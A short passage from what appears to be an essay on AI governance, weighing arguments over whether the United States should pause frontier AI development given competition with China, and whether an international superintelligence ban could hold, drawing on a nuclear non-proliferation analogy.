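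Amodei argues against a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sees the same foreign competition as a reason to pause. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. He would pause American research to show China that the United States is serious, try hard for a joint agreement, and resume as slowly as possible if China refused.

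The United States might lose less ground to China by slowing down than Amodei fears. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce the loss from a domestic veto but not eliminate it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

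The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues do not think a ban on superintelligence could work with even one such exception. A veto meant to prevent superintelligence would have to bind every country able to build it, while one country's laws can be enough for a veto over a single company's product.
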